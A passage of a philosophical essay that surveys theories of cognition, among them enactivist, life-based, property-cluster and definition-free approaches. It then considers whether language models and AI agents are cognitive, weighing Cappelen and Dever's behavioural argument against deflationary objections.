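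Pamela Lyon's biogenic approach begins with biology in general and the question of what cognition does for organisms. Lyon defines cognition, in a passage Dodig-Crnkovic quotes, as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with, values and interacts with its environment to meet "existential needs". The most basic of these are survival, growth and reproduction. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer criticise the strong form of cognitivism, the view that cognition is a special kind of information processing that naturally occurs in brains, with the human brain as the model case. The basal cognition research programme, described in *Reframing cognition*, instead starts with how simple organisms find what is useful and avoid harm. Its proponents expect this to help explain how later organisms, including people, do similar things.

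All these accounts reject the human standard for cognition. A bacterium would qualify on any of them, although it has no neurons, language or concepts. However, they explain less about the abilities that make human thought distinctive. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) point out that enactivists who find cognition in brainless organisms have to specify what brains contribute in the animals that have them. This matters for machines because language models lack the features that qualify bacteria as cognitive on these accounts, but can do many things, such as translating or writing proofs, that among organisms only people can do.

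### How enactivists assess language models

Barandiaran and Almendros assess ChatGPT and similar systems against three conditions, which correspond to the first three steps of the argument.

**Individuality** requires that the system produce or at least sustain itself. People build, power and repair a language model, and its hardware is unaffected by what the model processes or whether it processes anything. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since candidates include the weights, the hardware and the text passing through them.

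**Normativity** requires that a system's standards of success come from its own precarious existence. A language model's standards come from outside it, and its errors do not endanger it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models do not notice their mistakes unless prompted. This is out of date, because agents now test and revise their own work without further instructions. But the argument is mainly about where the standards come from, and better self-correction does not change that.

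**Interactional asymmetry** requires that the system be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A hospital patient may benefit from a nurse's care, but the nurse is the one acting. Language models partly meet this condition. They react to prompts, but they also add their own output to their input, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that connecting them to tools makes them more of a source of their interactions.

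They conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent but a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the texts it was trained on. They acknowledge that someone who accepts the computational view of the mind would find it hard to deny that such systems are agents. Their conclusion is about agency, so it counts against cognition in language models only if cognition requires agency. They say minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, but this is a claim about history and does not establish that minds could not arise in another way.

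In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) ask what happens when people talk to a language model. Enactivists call the way people create meaning together "participatory sense-making", which requires at least two autonomous agents. Cuffari and colleagues hold that language models have neither autonomy nor minds, so a conversation with one cannot strictly qualify. Yet they think most such conversations are closer to participatory sense-making than to ordinary tool use, because the human does extra work to make the exchange meaningful. People readily do this with much simpler devices. Users of automated insulin pumps, for instance, sometimes supply a voice for the pump. This could explain why a chatbot seems to understand even if it doesn't, but it is less useful for explaining how an AI agent finds and fixes a fault in a program while nobody is watching.

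*Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, 2026, in *Philosophies*) distinguishes cognition from intelligence, though people often treat the terms as equivalent. It defines cognition as the ongoing self-producing and sense-making organisation of living systems, and intelligence as how competently such an organisation solves problems in new or uncertain conditions. Both come in degrees. On this view, current AI can have "derivative intelligence" and functions that resemble cognition, but it is not cognitive "in the biological sense".

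### A life-centred limit

A definition that limits cognition to living things may repeat the mistake of limiting it to humans. Anyone who studied only organisms would find that every cognitive system they observed maintains itself, even if cognition did not require self-maintenance. Life-based accounts avoid this mistake only if they give a reason for limiting cognition to living things.

Lyon defines cognition in terms of organisms and their survival, so a language model could not meet the definition whatever it did. Dodig Crnkovic also excludes AI, by defining cognition as something living systems have, though the qualification "in the biological sense" leaves open that AI might be cognitive in another sense. Such definitions are reasonable for biologists who want to know what bacteria and people have in common, but they are not evidence that machines lack cognition.

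Barandiaran and Almendros offer a real argument, since none of their conditions mentions life. They draw the conditions from a survey of definitions in fields ranging from robotics to psychology. These definitions share the idea that an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms. Many machines fit that description as ordinarily understood. They fail only if "by itself" means that the system produces itself, and if its norms have to arise from that production. Barandiaran and Almendros defend this demanding reading by contrasting reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, with being blown towards it by the wind, which isn't. The difference is real, but we could also explain it without self-production, because the reaching depends on the person's information about where the bicycle is and would change if the bicycle moved.

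*Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) describes nonliving, synthetic "active materials" that propel themselves and can, in some circumstances, follow gradients, avoid obstacles, signal and coordinate in groups. If a bacterium is cognitive because it coordinates sensing and movement, we need a further reason to exclude a material that does something similar. In *Active materials*, McGivern (2020) observes that many discussions assume that only living things have minimal cognition. He argues that if we treat these materials as minimal models of cognition, we place them in the same class as the organisms they model, which makes minimal cognition a very inclusive concept. An enactivist would reply that the material has no stake in what happens to it, but that reply depends entirely on the claim that cognition requires a stake.

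### Machines with needs

Engineers could build a machine that has needs. A robot that has to find a charging point before its battery runs out, and that learns which routes are safe, has something like hunger, and its behaviour affects whether it keeps running. An enactivist can object that its engineers chose this goal and that a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, since anyone can recharge it later. One could reply that animals didn't choose their hunger either. A better objection is that an animal's hunger is part of the process that builds and repairs the animal, whereas the robot's search for power maintains only its supply of electricity.

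Suppose the robot also made its own replacement parts and would break down irreversibly if it stopped making them. The enactivist argument gives no reason to exclude it merely because it is made of metal. It would either count as alive or show that a system can have a stake without being alive. So the life-based accounts that rest on self-production exclude present AI but not every possible machine.

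Software that maintains itself is a harder case. In some artificial-life programs, a pattern inside the computer repairs its own boundary as a cell does. If autopoiesis is purely a matter of organisation, it is unclear why the pattern should not count as autopoietic. Enactivists can reply that the pattern does nothing to maintain the physical machine it depends on. But then organisation alone is not enough, and they have to explain why an autopoietic system must produce physical parts.

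The biologist Michael Levin, who co-wrote *Cognition spaces*, studies goal-directed behaviour in systems ranging from single cells to groups of organisms. Solé and colleagues discuss xenobots, small mobile constructs that researchers build from animal cells. Their collective, goal-directed behaviour arises from self-organisation and from their shape, which none of their ancestors had. Xenobots show that a living system's goals need not come from the natural selection of that kind of body, but they do not refute the life-based accounts, because they are made of living cells. Solé and colleagues also mention hybrots, which combine living tissue with electronic sensors and controls, and whose behaviour comes from the whole loop of tissue and electronics. A strict boundary between the living and the artificial is difficult to apply to hybrots.

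Solé and colleagues describe a research field called diverse intelligence, which treats the limits of cognition as an experimental question. Researchers test the tools of behavioural science and control theory on unfamiliar systems to see where the tools help. This approach does not assume that only living things can be cognitive. We still have to decide whether a system is cognitive just because it is useful to explain its behaviour in terms of goals.

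Language models present enactivists with a different problem. As *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out, theorists of embodied cognition long held that a system without the perspective of a living being could not have the kind of linguistic competence that these models now have. They must therefore accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that this level of competence does not require sense-making.

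Barandiaran and his co-authors in effect choose the second option, accepting what the models can do and attributing it to the training text, the model's processing and the human partner. This is consistent, but it weakens the link between sense-making and cognition. If a system can explain a joke or solve an unfamiliar problem without making sense of anything, sense-making is not needed for abilities that most people would call cognitive. An enactivist can still say that the system only produces the kind of performance that cognition produces in people. To make this more than a choice of words, the enactivist would need to identify something a system cannot do, or cannot do reliably, unless it has a stake in the result.

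### The four test cases

No defender of these accounts has ruled on all four test cases, so most of the verdicts here are inferences.

The **thermostat** resembles the governor in that its switch and the room's temperature affect each other, so a dynamicist could explain it without representations. But it is at least as simple as the governor, which van Gelder does not call cognitive. On the life-based accounts it clearly lacks cognition, because it does not produce itself and someone else sets its target temperature.

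The **lookup-table machine** fails on both views. Nothing in it changes continuously along with its surroundings, and it has nothing to maintain.

The slime mould is the best candidate on both the dynamical and the life-based accounts. The flow through its tubes and the width of the tubes influence each other in the way dynamicists look for. The life-based accounts add that the tubes carry food through an organism that would otherwise die. One difference between the mould and a computer simulation of it is therefore that the mould's survival depends on the result. Van Gelder and Port would probably exclude the simulation too, because they regard computational and dynamical systems as different in kind.

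The two views have different implications for a physical machine with the same dynamics as the mould. An engineer could in principle build an electrical circuit whose resistors adapt as the mould's tubes do. If the mould's path-finding is cognitive because of how its parts influence each other, so is the circuit's. On the life-based accounts, the circuit's path-finding is not cognitive, because the circuit does nothing to keep itself in existence.

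The language-model agent is a doubtful case for dynamicists. The agent and the file it edits affect each other, but they do so in turns, and the model works through separate tokens instead of changing smoothly with its surroundings. A dynamicist might more readily accept a robot that continuously adjusts its grip on a slippery object. Enactivists count neither machine as cognitive. The agent would have to start maintaining itself to come closer to qualifying, and finding the cause of the crash faster or more often would not help.

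## Cognition as a cluster of abilities, and the case for leaving it undefined

The accounts based on representation, information and self-maintenance put the limits of cognition in different places, and each limit is hard to justify. One response, in Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015), is to identify cognition by a group of abilities that tend to occur together for a reason, rather than by a single feature that all cognitive systems share. Other researchers would leave the word undefined or stop using it.

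### A cluster with a common cause

Buckner adapts the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea about natural kinds, the categories about which scientists can usefully generalise. Uranium and chimpanzees are good candidates, but toaster-sized things are not, because we can infer little else about something from its being that size. A natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster if many scientifically interesting properties tend to occur together in its members and at least one shared mechanism explains why.

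Metals, for example, conduct electricity and heat well, and most are also solid, shiny and dense. These properties go together because the outer electrons of metal atoms can move freely through the material. Mercury is liquid at room temperature but is still a metal. The mechanism helps to explain such exceptions, since metals differ in their outer electrons and therefore in how well they conduct and the temperature at which they melt.

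Without a shared mechanism, a list of cognitive abilities might reflect only what psychologists happen to find interesting. It would also define cognition purely by behaviour, so a system could qualify however it produced that behaviour.

Buckner draws his list of abilities from the experiments that psychologists use to decide whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive or comes from something simpler, such as a reflex or basic association. A process can be cognitive without having every ability on the list, but one or two are not enough. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating can learn very quickly to avoid the taste of that food. Buckner does not count this learning as cognitive, because it seems to link only tastes with nausea and the animal cannot readily suppress it.

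### Eight kinds of flexibility

All the abilities on the list are kinds of flexibility. Buckner's paper predates today's language-model agents, so the claims below about agents are inferences from how they work and what they do in ordinary use, not from versions of the animal tests.

1. **Context-sensitivity** is responding differently to the same cue in different circumstances. Vervet monkeys that hear an eagle alarm leave the tree if they are in the treetops, but take deeper cover if they are in the bushes. The evidence for agents is plentiful. The same error message can lead an agent to make different changes, depending on what it has found in the other files.

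2. **Speed** means solving new problems quickly. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems in which they had to choose between two objects. The objects kept changing, but the monkeys came to use the first trial of each problem to find out which one brought the reward. Language models can often pick up an invented rule from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. They do so only after a very long period of pretraining, but Harlow's monkeys also needed a lot of practice before they learned quickly.

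3. **Class formation** is sorting things by a firm boundary and not just by how similar they look. Pigeons that had trained with only one triangle responded less and less as new figures looked less like it. Pigeons that had trained with many triangles responded to triangles and then stopped abruptly at figures that were not triangles. An agent can apply a stated rule to files that have little else in common. To find out whether it forms equally sharp categories from examples, someone would have to run a version of the pigeon test.

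4. **Higher-order and abstract learning** concerns relations between things. A chimpanzee called Sarah completed analogies such as "marked paper is to marker as painted can is to paintbrush". A language model can complete this one too, but it may have met similar analogies in its training text. Analogies between newly invented symbols would be better evidence, much as pigeons that had learned "same" and "different" had to apply them to pictures they had never seen.

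5. **Multi-modality** is combining information from different senses. Experimenters led a horse past another horse that knew it, then played a call from where it had gone. The watching horse looked sooner and for longer if the call belonged to a different animal. A model that accepts only text cannot do anything like this. Many current models also accept images, and an agent that reads an error message in a screenshot and then finds the relevant file has combined the two.

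6. **Inhibition** is suppressing a response that no longer works. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson imagine a cat in a looking-glass world where its food bowl retreats as the cat approaches and comes nearer as it backs away. A cat that walks to the bowl because it wants food and believes that walking will get it there should learn to back away. Agents do drop a suspected cause when a test rules it out, but a well-practised response would be a harder test. For instance, one could change a detail of a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong.

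7. **Monotonic integration** is putting separate pieces of information into a single order. An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D. Each of these was right in one of its two training pairs, so a simple record of rewards gives no reason to prefer B. Animals that have learned the order also tend to judge distant pairs, such as A and E, faster and more accurately than close ones. An agent can write the whole order in its reasoning trace and read off the answer, which solves the problem but perhaps not in the way an animal does.

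8. **Generating and monitoring expectations** is the last item. Rooks looked longer at pictures in which an object had no possible means of support, which suggests that the pictures violated an expectation. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate its surprise directly as −log<sub>2</sub> p. A token with a probability of one half gives 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. This shows that the model generates expectations about text. Monitoring them requires more, such as changing course when a program's output differs from the prediction, which agents also do.

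Agents therefore plausibly have most of the eight abilities, although the evidence is strongest for context-sensitivity and weakest for those whose animal tests were designed to rule out a shortcut.

### Do the abilities belong together?

Most research groups study only one or two of these abilities, so there is little direct evidence that they cluster even in animals. Buckner relies partly on a 2008 review by Louis Lefebvre and Daniel Sol, in which tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and success at reversing a learned choice were correlated across many birds and mammals. If the abilities were unrelated and competed for the same bodily resources, we might expect some animals that are good at one to be bad at another, but such trade-offs seem to be rare.

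There are two main candidates for the shared mechanism. One is the medial temporal lobe, a region of the mammalian brain that includes the hippocampus and seems to specialise in recording relations between stimuli. Birds have a corresponding structure. The other is a pattern of connections that occurs in many networks throughout the brain. The size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability, and measures that include the whole cortex predict far more, which counts against the first candidate. Buckner suggests that the two proposals may be compatible, since the medial temporal lobe might help set up networks elsewhere in the brain.

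Whether a machine can qualify depends on how specifically we describe this mechanism. If it has to be a hippocampus, no AI system has it, and it is doubtful that octopuses or bees do. If it can be any process that rapidly encodes relations between stimuli, then language models are serious candidates, because they use attention, an operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Buckner says nothing about brains is special apart from how they work, and that artificial agents could in principle be flexible in the right ways, though they may be harder to build than people suppose.

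The other test cases are easier. A thermostat has none of the eight abilities, and a slime mould's habituation is at most a limited form of one or two of them. The lookup-table machine could pass verbal versions of many of the tests, but it only finds and copies stored lines, so the abilities would not have the right common cause.

The theory also weakens a common objection to machine cognition, that the system has merely learned associations. Michael Frank and colleagues built a model that explains rats' choice of B over D by differences in associative strength, without rule-based inference. They offered it as an alternative to cognitive explanations. But the model works only because its network, which imitates the hippocampus, represents combinations of stimuli. Buckner concludes that it describes a cognitive process at a lower level. So to judge whether a system that learns by association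 is cognitive, we also need to know what it associates.

### The search for a mark of the cognitive

Treating cognition as a cluster of abilities leaves borderline cases. Many philosophers want something sharper, a mark of the cognitive, which would give necessary and sufficient conditions for cognition. Adams and Aizawa proposed one necessary condition, underived content. Philosophers want a full mark so that they can determine which systems have cognition, show which approaches to studying it are worth pursuing, and decide which disciplines belong to cognitive science.

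Some philosophers argue that nobody can currently supply such a mark. Cognitive science has split into research traditions that imply different definitions. The classical tradition defines cognition as computation over symbols, whereas many enactivists deny that it is computation at all. Theorists also disagree about whether cognition essentially depends on the environment. These claims contradict each other, so we cannot accept them all as partial descriptions of one complicated thing. Counting a process as cognitive if it fits any of the definitions would endorse every existing approach and serve none of the three purposes.

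We therefore have to choose, but evidence does not settle the choice, because the traditions disagree about what the evidence shows. Opponents of representation accept that internal states affect behaviour but deny that these states represent anything. Van Gelder and Bechtel, for example, agreed on how Watt's governor worked but disagreed about whether its arms represented anything.

Arguments have also failed to eliminate whole traditions. Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism was very influential, but some behaviourists carried on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a rigorous analysis of the limits of simple neural networks, but neural networks later became the basis of language models.

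Even researchers in the same tradition can propose different marks of cognition. According to active inference, a life-based theory, organisms persist by predicting what they will sense and acting to make the predictions come true. Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy accept this theory and hold that cognition requires a sophisticated ability to infer what would happen under alternative courses of action, which not all living things have. Julian Kiverstein and Matt Sims also accept it, but they identify cognition with a kind of anticipation that all or nearly all living things have. They would include all of biology in cognitive science, which Corcoran and his co-authors resist.

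Anyone content to wait for the traditions to merge, or for one of them to become generally accepted, must think that cognitive science can progress without a mark of the cognitive. If it can, much of the reason for wanting one disappears.

This is a good argument that researchers will not agree on a mark of cognition soon, but it does not show that no such mark exists or that every proposal is equally well supported. Its weakest step is from respecting several traditions to treating their definitions of cognition as equals. An approach may be worth pursuing because it produces good experiments, even if its definition is wrong. Someone who favours one definition still has to give reasons for it that do not assume its tradition is right.

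### Working without a definition

In *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* (2017), the philosopher Mikio Akagi suggests that an account of cognition should describe the experts' disagreement instead of taking sides. It would sort phenomena into those that experts generally agree are cognitive, those they generally agree are not, and those they dispute. It should also explain why the disputed cases are disputed. For example, Paco Calvo Garzón thinks that plants have cognition because they represent their surroundings, and William Ramsey replies that nothing plants do deserves to be called representation. An account could explain this dispute by saying that cognition involves representation and leaving open what counts as representation, since that is what the two disagree about.

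Akagi argues that the disagreement is partly a sign of progress. In the 1920s it would have seemed bizarre to call sensation or emotion cognitive. Researchers extended the term after finding that these processes have more in common with thought than expected. A definition that takes sides now would mix what researchers have learned with guesses about what they will learn. Akagi also makes this complaint about Buckner's theory, and is alarmed that it excludes some learned taste aversions.

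On Akagi's approach, cognition in language models would presumably count as disputed. That is accurate and useful to someone new to the subject, but it does not help someone who already knows about the dispute and wants to know which side is right. Akagi also sets out what a successful account would have to do, but does not provide one.

In *On (not) defining cognition* (2017), the philosopher Colin Allen argues that cognitive scientists do not need to define cognition, just as biologists do not need to define life. Experts on fish do not worry that "fish" has no neat definition, even though most fish lay eggs and most have scales, with exceptions to both. "Cognition" is an umbrella term, and nearly all experiments and models concern something more specific, such as memory or decision-making. Even researchers who try to combine these capacities in a single model do not use a definition of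 cognition to decide what to include.

Allen's main example is a 1972 experiment by Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland. Some bacteria tumble at random in a uniform liquid but swim steadily towards a chemical that attracts them. Their bodies are too short, and the concentrations too low, for them to find the direction by comparing the concentration at their two ends. Macnab and Koshland proposed that a bacterium instead compares the present concentration with that of a moment earlier. To test this, they raised the concentration everywhere at once, so no direction was better than any other. The bacteria stopped tumbling and swam steadily, each in whatever direction it had been heading.

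The bacteria must therefore keep some trace of the earlier concentration. Macnab and Koshland called this "memory", in quotation marks. Biologists have since become more willing to drop the quotation marks, as they have found similarities between bacterial mechanisms and those of other systems with memory. None of this research required deciding first whether bacteria have cognition.

Heyes takes a similar view in the symposium by Bayne and colleagues. She thinks the word "cognition" only points towards an area of study, and that extending it to new systems is justified if productive research follows. Ölveczky goes further and suggests that neuroscientists give up the word. He argues that neural circuits carry out algorithms, so researchers would understand the circuits better if they developed a vocabulary for describing those algorithms precisely.

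This is good advice for studying a particular circuit but less helpful for comparing systems. Two very different algorithms may both store information for later use, and we need a word for what they have in common. "Memory" is one such word, and people also disagree about what it covers.

### Mapping cognition

Solé and colleagues replace a definition with what they call cognition spaces. They choose a few characteristics, use them as the axes of a three-dimensional diagram, place many systems in it, and look at where the systems cluster and which regions are empty. There are three such spaces:

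| Space | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems without neurons, and some neighbours for comparison | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, xenobots |
| Nervous systems and artificial agents | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Ant colonies, humans, robots |
| Humans working with AI | AI's cognitive complexity, human control, depth of exchange | Early chatbots, language models |

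The empty regions may still represent possible kinds of cognition, because evolution has explored only some designs and experimenters prefer materials and timescales they already know how to work with. Solé and colleagues expect that hybrids of living and artificial parts could fill some of the gaps.

The largest gap in the second space concerns agency, the capacity of a system to maintain itself through its own actions. Artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues also give agency a mathematical form. Let V be how far a system is from falling apart or ceasing to function, and let a policy π be its way of choosing actions. The expected total of V over a period T is

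J(π) = E[∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> V dt],

and agency is |∂J/∂π|, which measures how much J changes when the policy changes. Suppose a bacterium that swims towards food keeps V at 8 for ten hours, for a total of 80, while one that swims at random averages 3, for a total of 30. How it swims matters a great deal to its survival. If a language model would keep running for the same ten hours however it answered, then J would be the same for every policy and its agency would be zero.

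The formula does not quite match the verbal definition. If developers delete poor models, the formula gives a model some agency even though the model does nothing to maintain itself. Conversely, a prisoner whose guards provide food and medicine whatever he does might score very low while thinking hard about philosophy. These results are acceptable if agency is one axis among several, but it would be a mistake to treat low agency as low cognition.

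The spaces have no units, so a system's position is only a rough judgement relative to the others, and the size of a gap means little. The choice of axes also affects which regions look empty, and the paper is inconsistent about the axes of the human–AI space. Its main text lists human control as an axis, but the diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead. The spaces are therefore better for suggesting comparisons than for testing claims. They can still show that a language-model agent is far from a bacterium in one respect and close to a person in another, without combining the differences into a single verdict.

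### What is left of the question about machines

If no scientific result depends on the word "cognition", we can follow Byrne's approach and ask narrower questions about machines. The answers may differ between capacities. For example, an agent might use what it learned yesterday but fail to abandon a plan when circumstances change. A user would learn more from knowing this than from being told that the agent has cognition. The cognition thesis would then divide into separate claims about memory, learning and other capacities, some much better supported than others.

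Akagi gives a practical reason to care where the boundary of cognition lies. Researchers use definitions of cognition to argue about what cognitive scientists should study, and public money is limited. If plants have no cognition, he says, we should not pay for research on plant cognition. But a funding body could judge such research by its results. Kasey Markel failed to find associative learning in peas, which was a reason for caution about the claim that they have it, however cognition is defined.

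A stronger reply is that people who argue about a word may be arguing about how to use it, as they do with "justice". Pointing out that they use it differently does not settle that argument, because some uses serve a purpose better than others. *Demarcating cognition* (Keijzer, 2020) proposes separating "cognition" from our intuitions about minds and tying it to a material domain of research. Its subtitle, "the cognitive life sciences", suggests that this domain is living things, which would exclude machines by definition, as Lyon's account does.

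Splitting the question also doesn't remove the disagreement about standards. Someone who doubts that a machine has cognition can equally doubt that its stored notes are really memory. The narrower dispute is usually easier to make progress on, because it is clearer what the system would have to do, but the answer can still depend on how demanding the definition is.

The narrower questions also leave out whether the abilities belong together, which is the subject of Buckner's theory. If they do, a system's success on some tests is a reason to expect success on others. This may be less true of machines than of animals, since engineers can add one ability without the rest, for example by connecting a model to a memory store. Researchers could test many models on all eight kinds of flexibility and see whether those that score well on one also score well on the others. A correlation would not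 be enough to show that the abilities belong together, because models with more training might do better at everything. But if disabling one mechanism inside a model impaired most of the eight abilities and left its other skills largely intact, that would be a reason to group those abilities under one name, whether or not the name was "cognition".

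## Attributing cognition to language models from their behaviour, and the deflationary reply

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that researchers should start from everyday observations of what language models do, such as a chatbot understanding a question, without first defining cognition. They think these observations are better evidence about the models' minds than any theory of the mind or any study of the models' computations. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

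### The Whole Hog argument

The first premise is a set of observations. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user points out that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the error and changes its answer. The second premise links such acts to mental states:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
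2. Anything that reliably and correctly answers varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. Anything that answers questions performs actions, because answering is a speech act.
5. Anything that acts has intentions, and therefore goals.
6. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

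Cappelen and Dever conclude that language models know, believe, want, plan and act. They argue for all of these together because each supports the others. For instance, the case that a system has beliefs is stronger if it also acts. They treat these links as evidence rather than definitions, so someone who sees an action has good reason to infer an intention, even if actions without intentions are possible.

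The argument leaves out consciousness. Cappelen and Dever think it is exceptionally hard to study and doubt that the word refers to a single thing. They add that researchers already investigate belief and planning in animals without settling which animals are conscious.

The argument relies on the word "understands" in its first premise, where a more cautious observer would report only that ChatGPT produced a suitable reply and then ask what explains it. Cappelen and Dever respond that people are opaque too, and that we credit them with understanding without examining their neurons. They add that hundreds of millions of users take ChatGPT to understand them while knowing that it is not a living thing. But the users' agreement doesn't support the claim if they are all prone to the same error. Almost everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film described the moving shapes as acting like people.

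They give a better defence when they discuss ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They deny that ELIZA had the abilities it seemed to have, because it worked only in a narrow domain and adjusted crudely to what people typed. Language models can discuss almost anything and respond to fine details. Their greater range and flexibility is a good reason to treat them differently from ELIZA, but researchers have to test how far that flexibility extends.

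The links in the second premise come from the human case, and they may not hold for machines. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to many different sums. If that counts as answering questions, the second and third links imply that the calculator has beliefs about arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that it does not really answer questions because it does not understand them, but if answering requires understanding, a sceptic won't accept that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering questions.

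### The "Just an X" fallacy

Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive when they criticise their opponents. The writer Cal Newport said that ChatGPT "just cranks out words", and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called them little more than "autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever say that such remarks commit the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that does not mean he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil and is also a work of art.

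A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. But the sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of text, and arguing that prediction explains it well enough without understanding. That argument is legitimate, and whether it succeeds depends on how good the explanation is.

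Millière and Buckner identify a more specific mistake, the redescription fallacy. This is the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers pretrain it to predict the next token. But developers also posttrain models, which optimises them for other things. It is also a mistake to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but crows can do more than reproduce.

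Lin (2026) adds in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the "autocomplete" label fits a model fresh from pretraining better than it fits the products people use. An agent's software carries out the commands the model writes, so the whole system can control a process even though each call to the model still only predicts tokens.

Cappelen and Dever also object to treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago. Failures can still show which abilities a system has. If a safecracker can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, we credit him with a narrower skill, and his accomplices can plan around it. If his failures follow no pattern, we must credit him with either a strong but unreliable skill or a weak one that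 predicts very little.

Some critics compare language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They suggest that a model that seems to plan may only be recalling roughly how people talk about plans. Cappelen and Dever respond by imagining a "Clever Mathematician", who proves theorems by writing a few marks, watching his colleagues' faces and continuing with whatever pleases them. They argue that if he can prove lemmas and use them in further proofs, he is a mathematician with an unusual method. One could object that his colleagues are doing the mathematics, since he could prove nothing in an empty room. This objection is weaker against language models, because they can work without the people who wrote their training texts.

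### Grounding, bodies and other claimed lacks

Many critics object that language models lack something cognition requires. Cappelen and Dever reply either that the missing thing is unnecessary or that models have it after all. To show that something is unnecessary, they look for people who lack it. Humans differ greatly in their senses, abilities and ways of life, and a proposed requirement must be wrong if it excludes people who plainly think.

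One deflationary argument is that language models lack **grounding**, a connection between words and the things they refer to. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns the statistical patterns in two English speakers' messages. It comes to predict their replies very accurately, but has never observed the things they discuss and could not pick them out. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning cannot be learned from the form of language alone.

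Cappelen and Dever answer with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's causal and social connections with the world. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can write about the mountains because other people's words connect them with the place. A language model's training text could connect it with things in the same way. Speakers also don't have to be able to identify what they refer to. Someone can use the name "Gödel" to talk about Gödel while being entirely wrong about who he was.

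This is a good reply to the claim that learning from text rules out reference, but it does not show that models refer. Saul Kripke, a leading externalist, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as earlier speakers did. Whether language models have such intentions is part of the dispute. Cappelen and Dever also dismiss the octopus and Searle's Chinese Room as strange stories that count for little compared with billions of real conversations. That does not answer Searle, who stipulates that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's.

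Critics also object that language models lack a **body**. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about our world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever point out that many people revise their beliefs badly and still have beliefs. They also told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT's stated confidence that the marble was red was 99.9 per cent, and it fell to zero when they added that the marble was small.

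Critics may object that ChatGPT had only received more text. Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT is in contact with the world through text, much as we are through our senses, and that a system can check one piece of testimony against another. The objection is also less relevant to current agents, because an agent that runs a program and receives an error message gets evidence about the program that does not depend on anyone's testimony.

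Cappelen and Dever often prefer to reverse the objection. Suppose there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith has no gun. If the evidence that he shot Jones is much better than the evidence that he has no gun, we should conclude that he has one. Similarly, if answering questions requires grounding, and ChatGPT answers questions, then it must be grounded.

The reasoning is valid, but each time it relies on the observation that the sceptic disputes. They take it furthest with desire. If wanting something requires the capacity for pleasure, and pleasure must be "brutely experiential", they are prepared to conclude that language models can have such pleasure. They set consciousness aside at the start, but here they come close to inferring it from the fact that ChatGPT answers questions.

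### What the lookup-table machine proves

Block's lookup-table machine is the classic reason to doubt that we can recognise cognition from conversation. The argument is short:

1. The machine could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour.
2. It would only find and copy stored lines, so any intelligence in them would belong to the people who compiled the list.
3. So sensible conversation does not guarantee that the speaker has cognition.

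If this is right, conversational behaviour alone is not enough to define cognition, because how a system produces its replies also matters. The argument does not refute Cappelen and Dever, who treat behaviour as evidence of cognition rather than as its definition, since evidence can be strong without being conclusive.

The size of the table also limits what we can infer about real systems. Block's machine would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries for a conversation of twenty turns. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. It cannot store a reply to every conversation, so it must construct replies from much less stored material. The lookup-table argument gives us a reason to ask how the model produces its replies, but no reason to think that it retrieves them.

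### Shallow pattern matching

Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated form of scepticism, according to which language models mostly interpolate (handle cases similar enough to their training examples) rather than extrapolate (handle cases unlike any of them). A model could then succeed at many tasks because its training covered similar ones, without grasping what the tasks have in common. The main evidence is that models are brittle, in that superficial changes to the wording or structure of a task can make their performance collapse.

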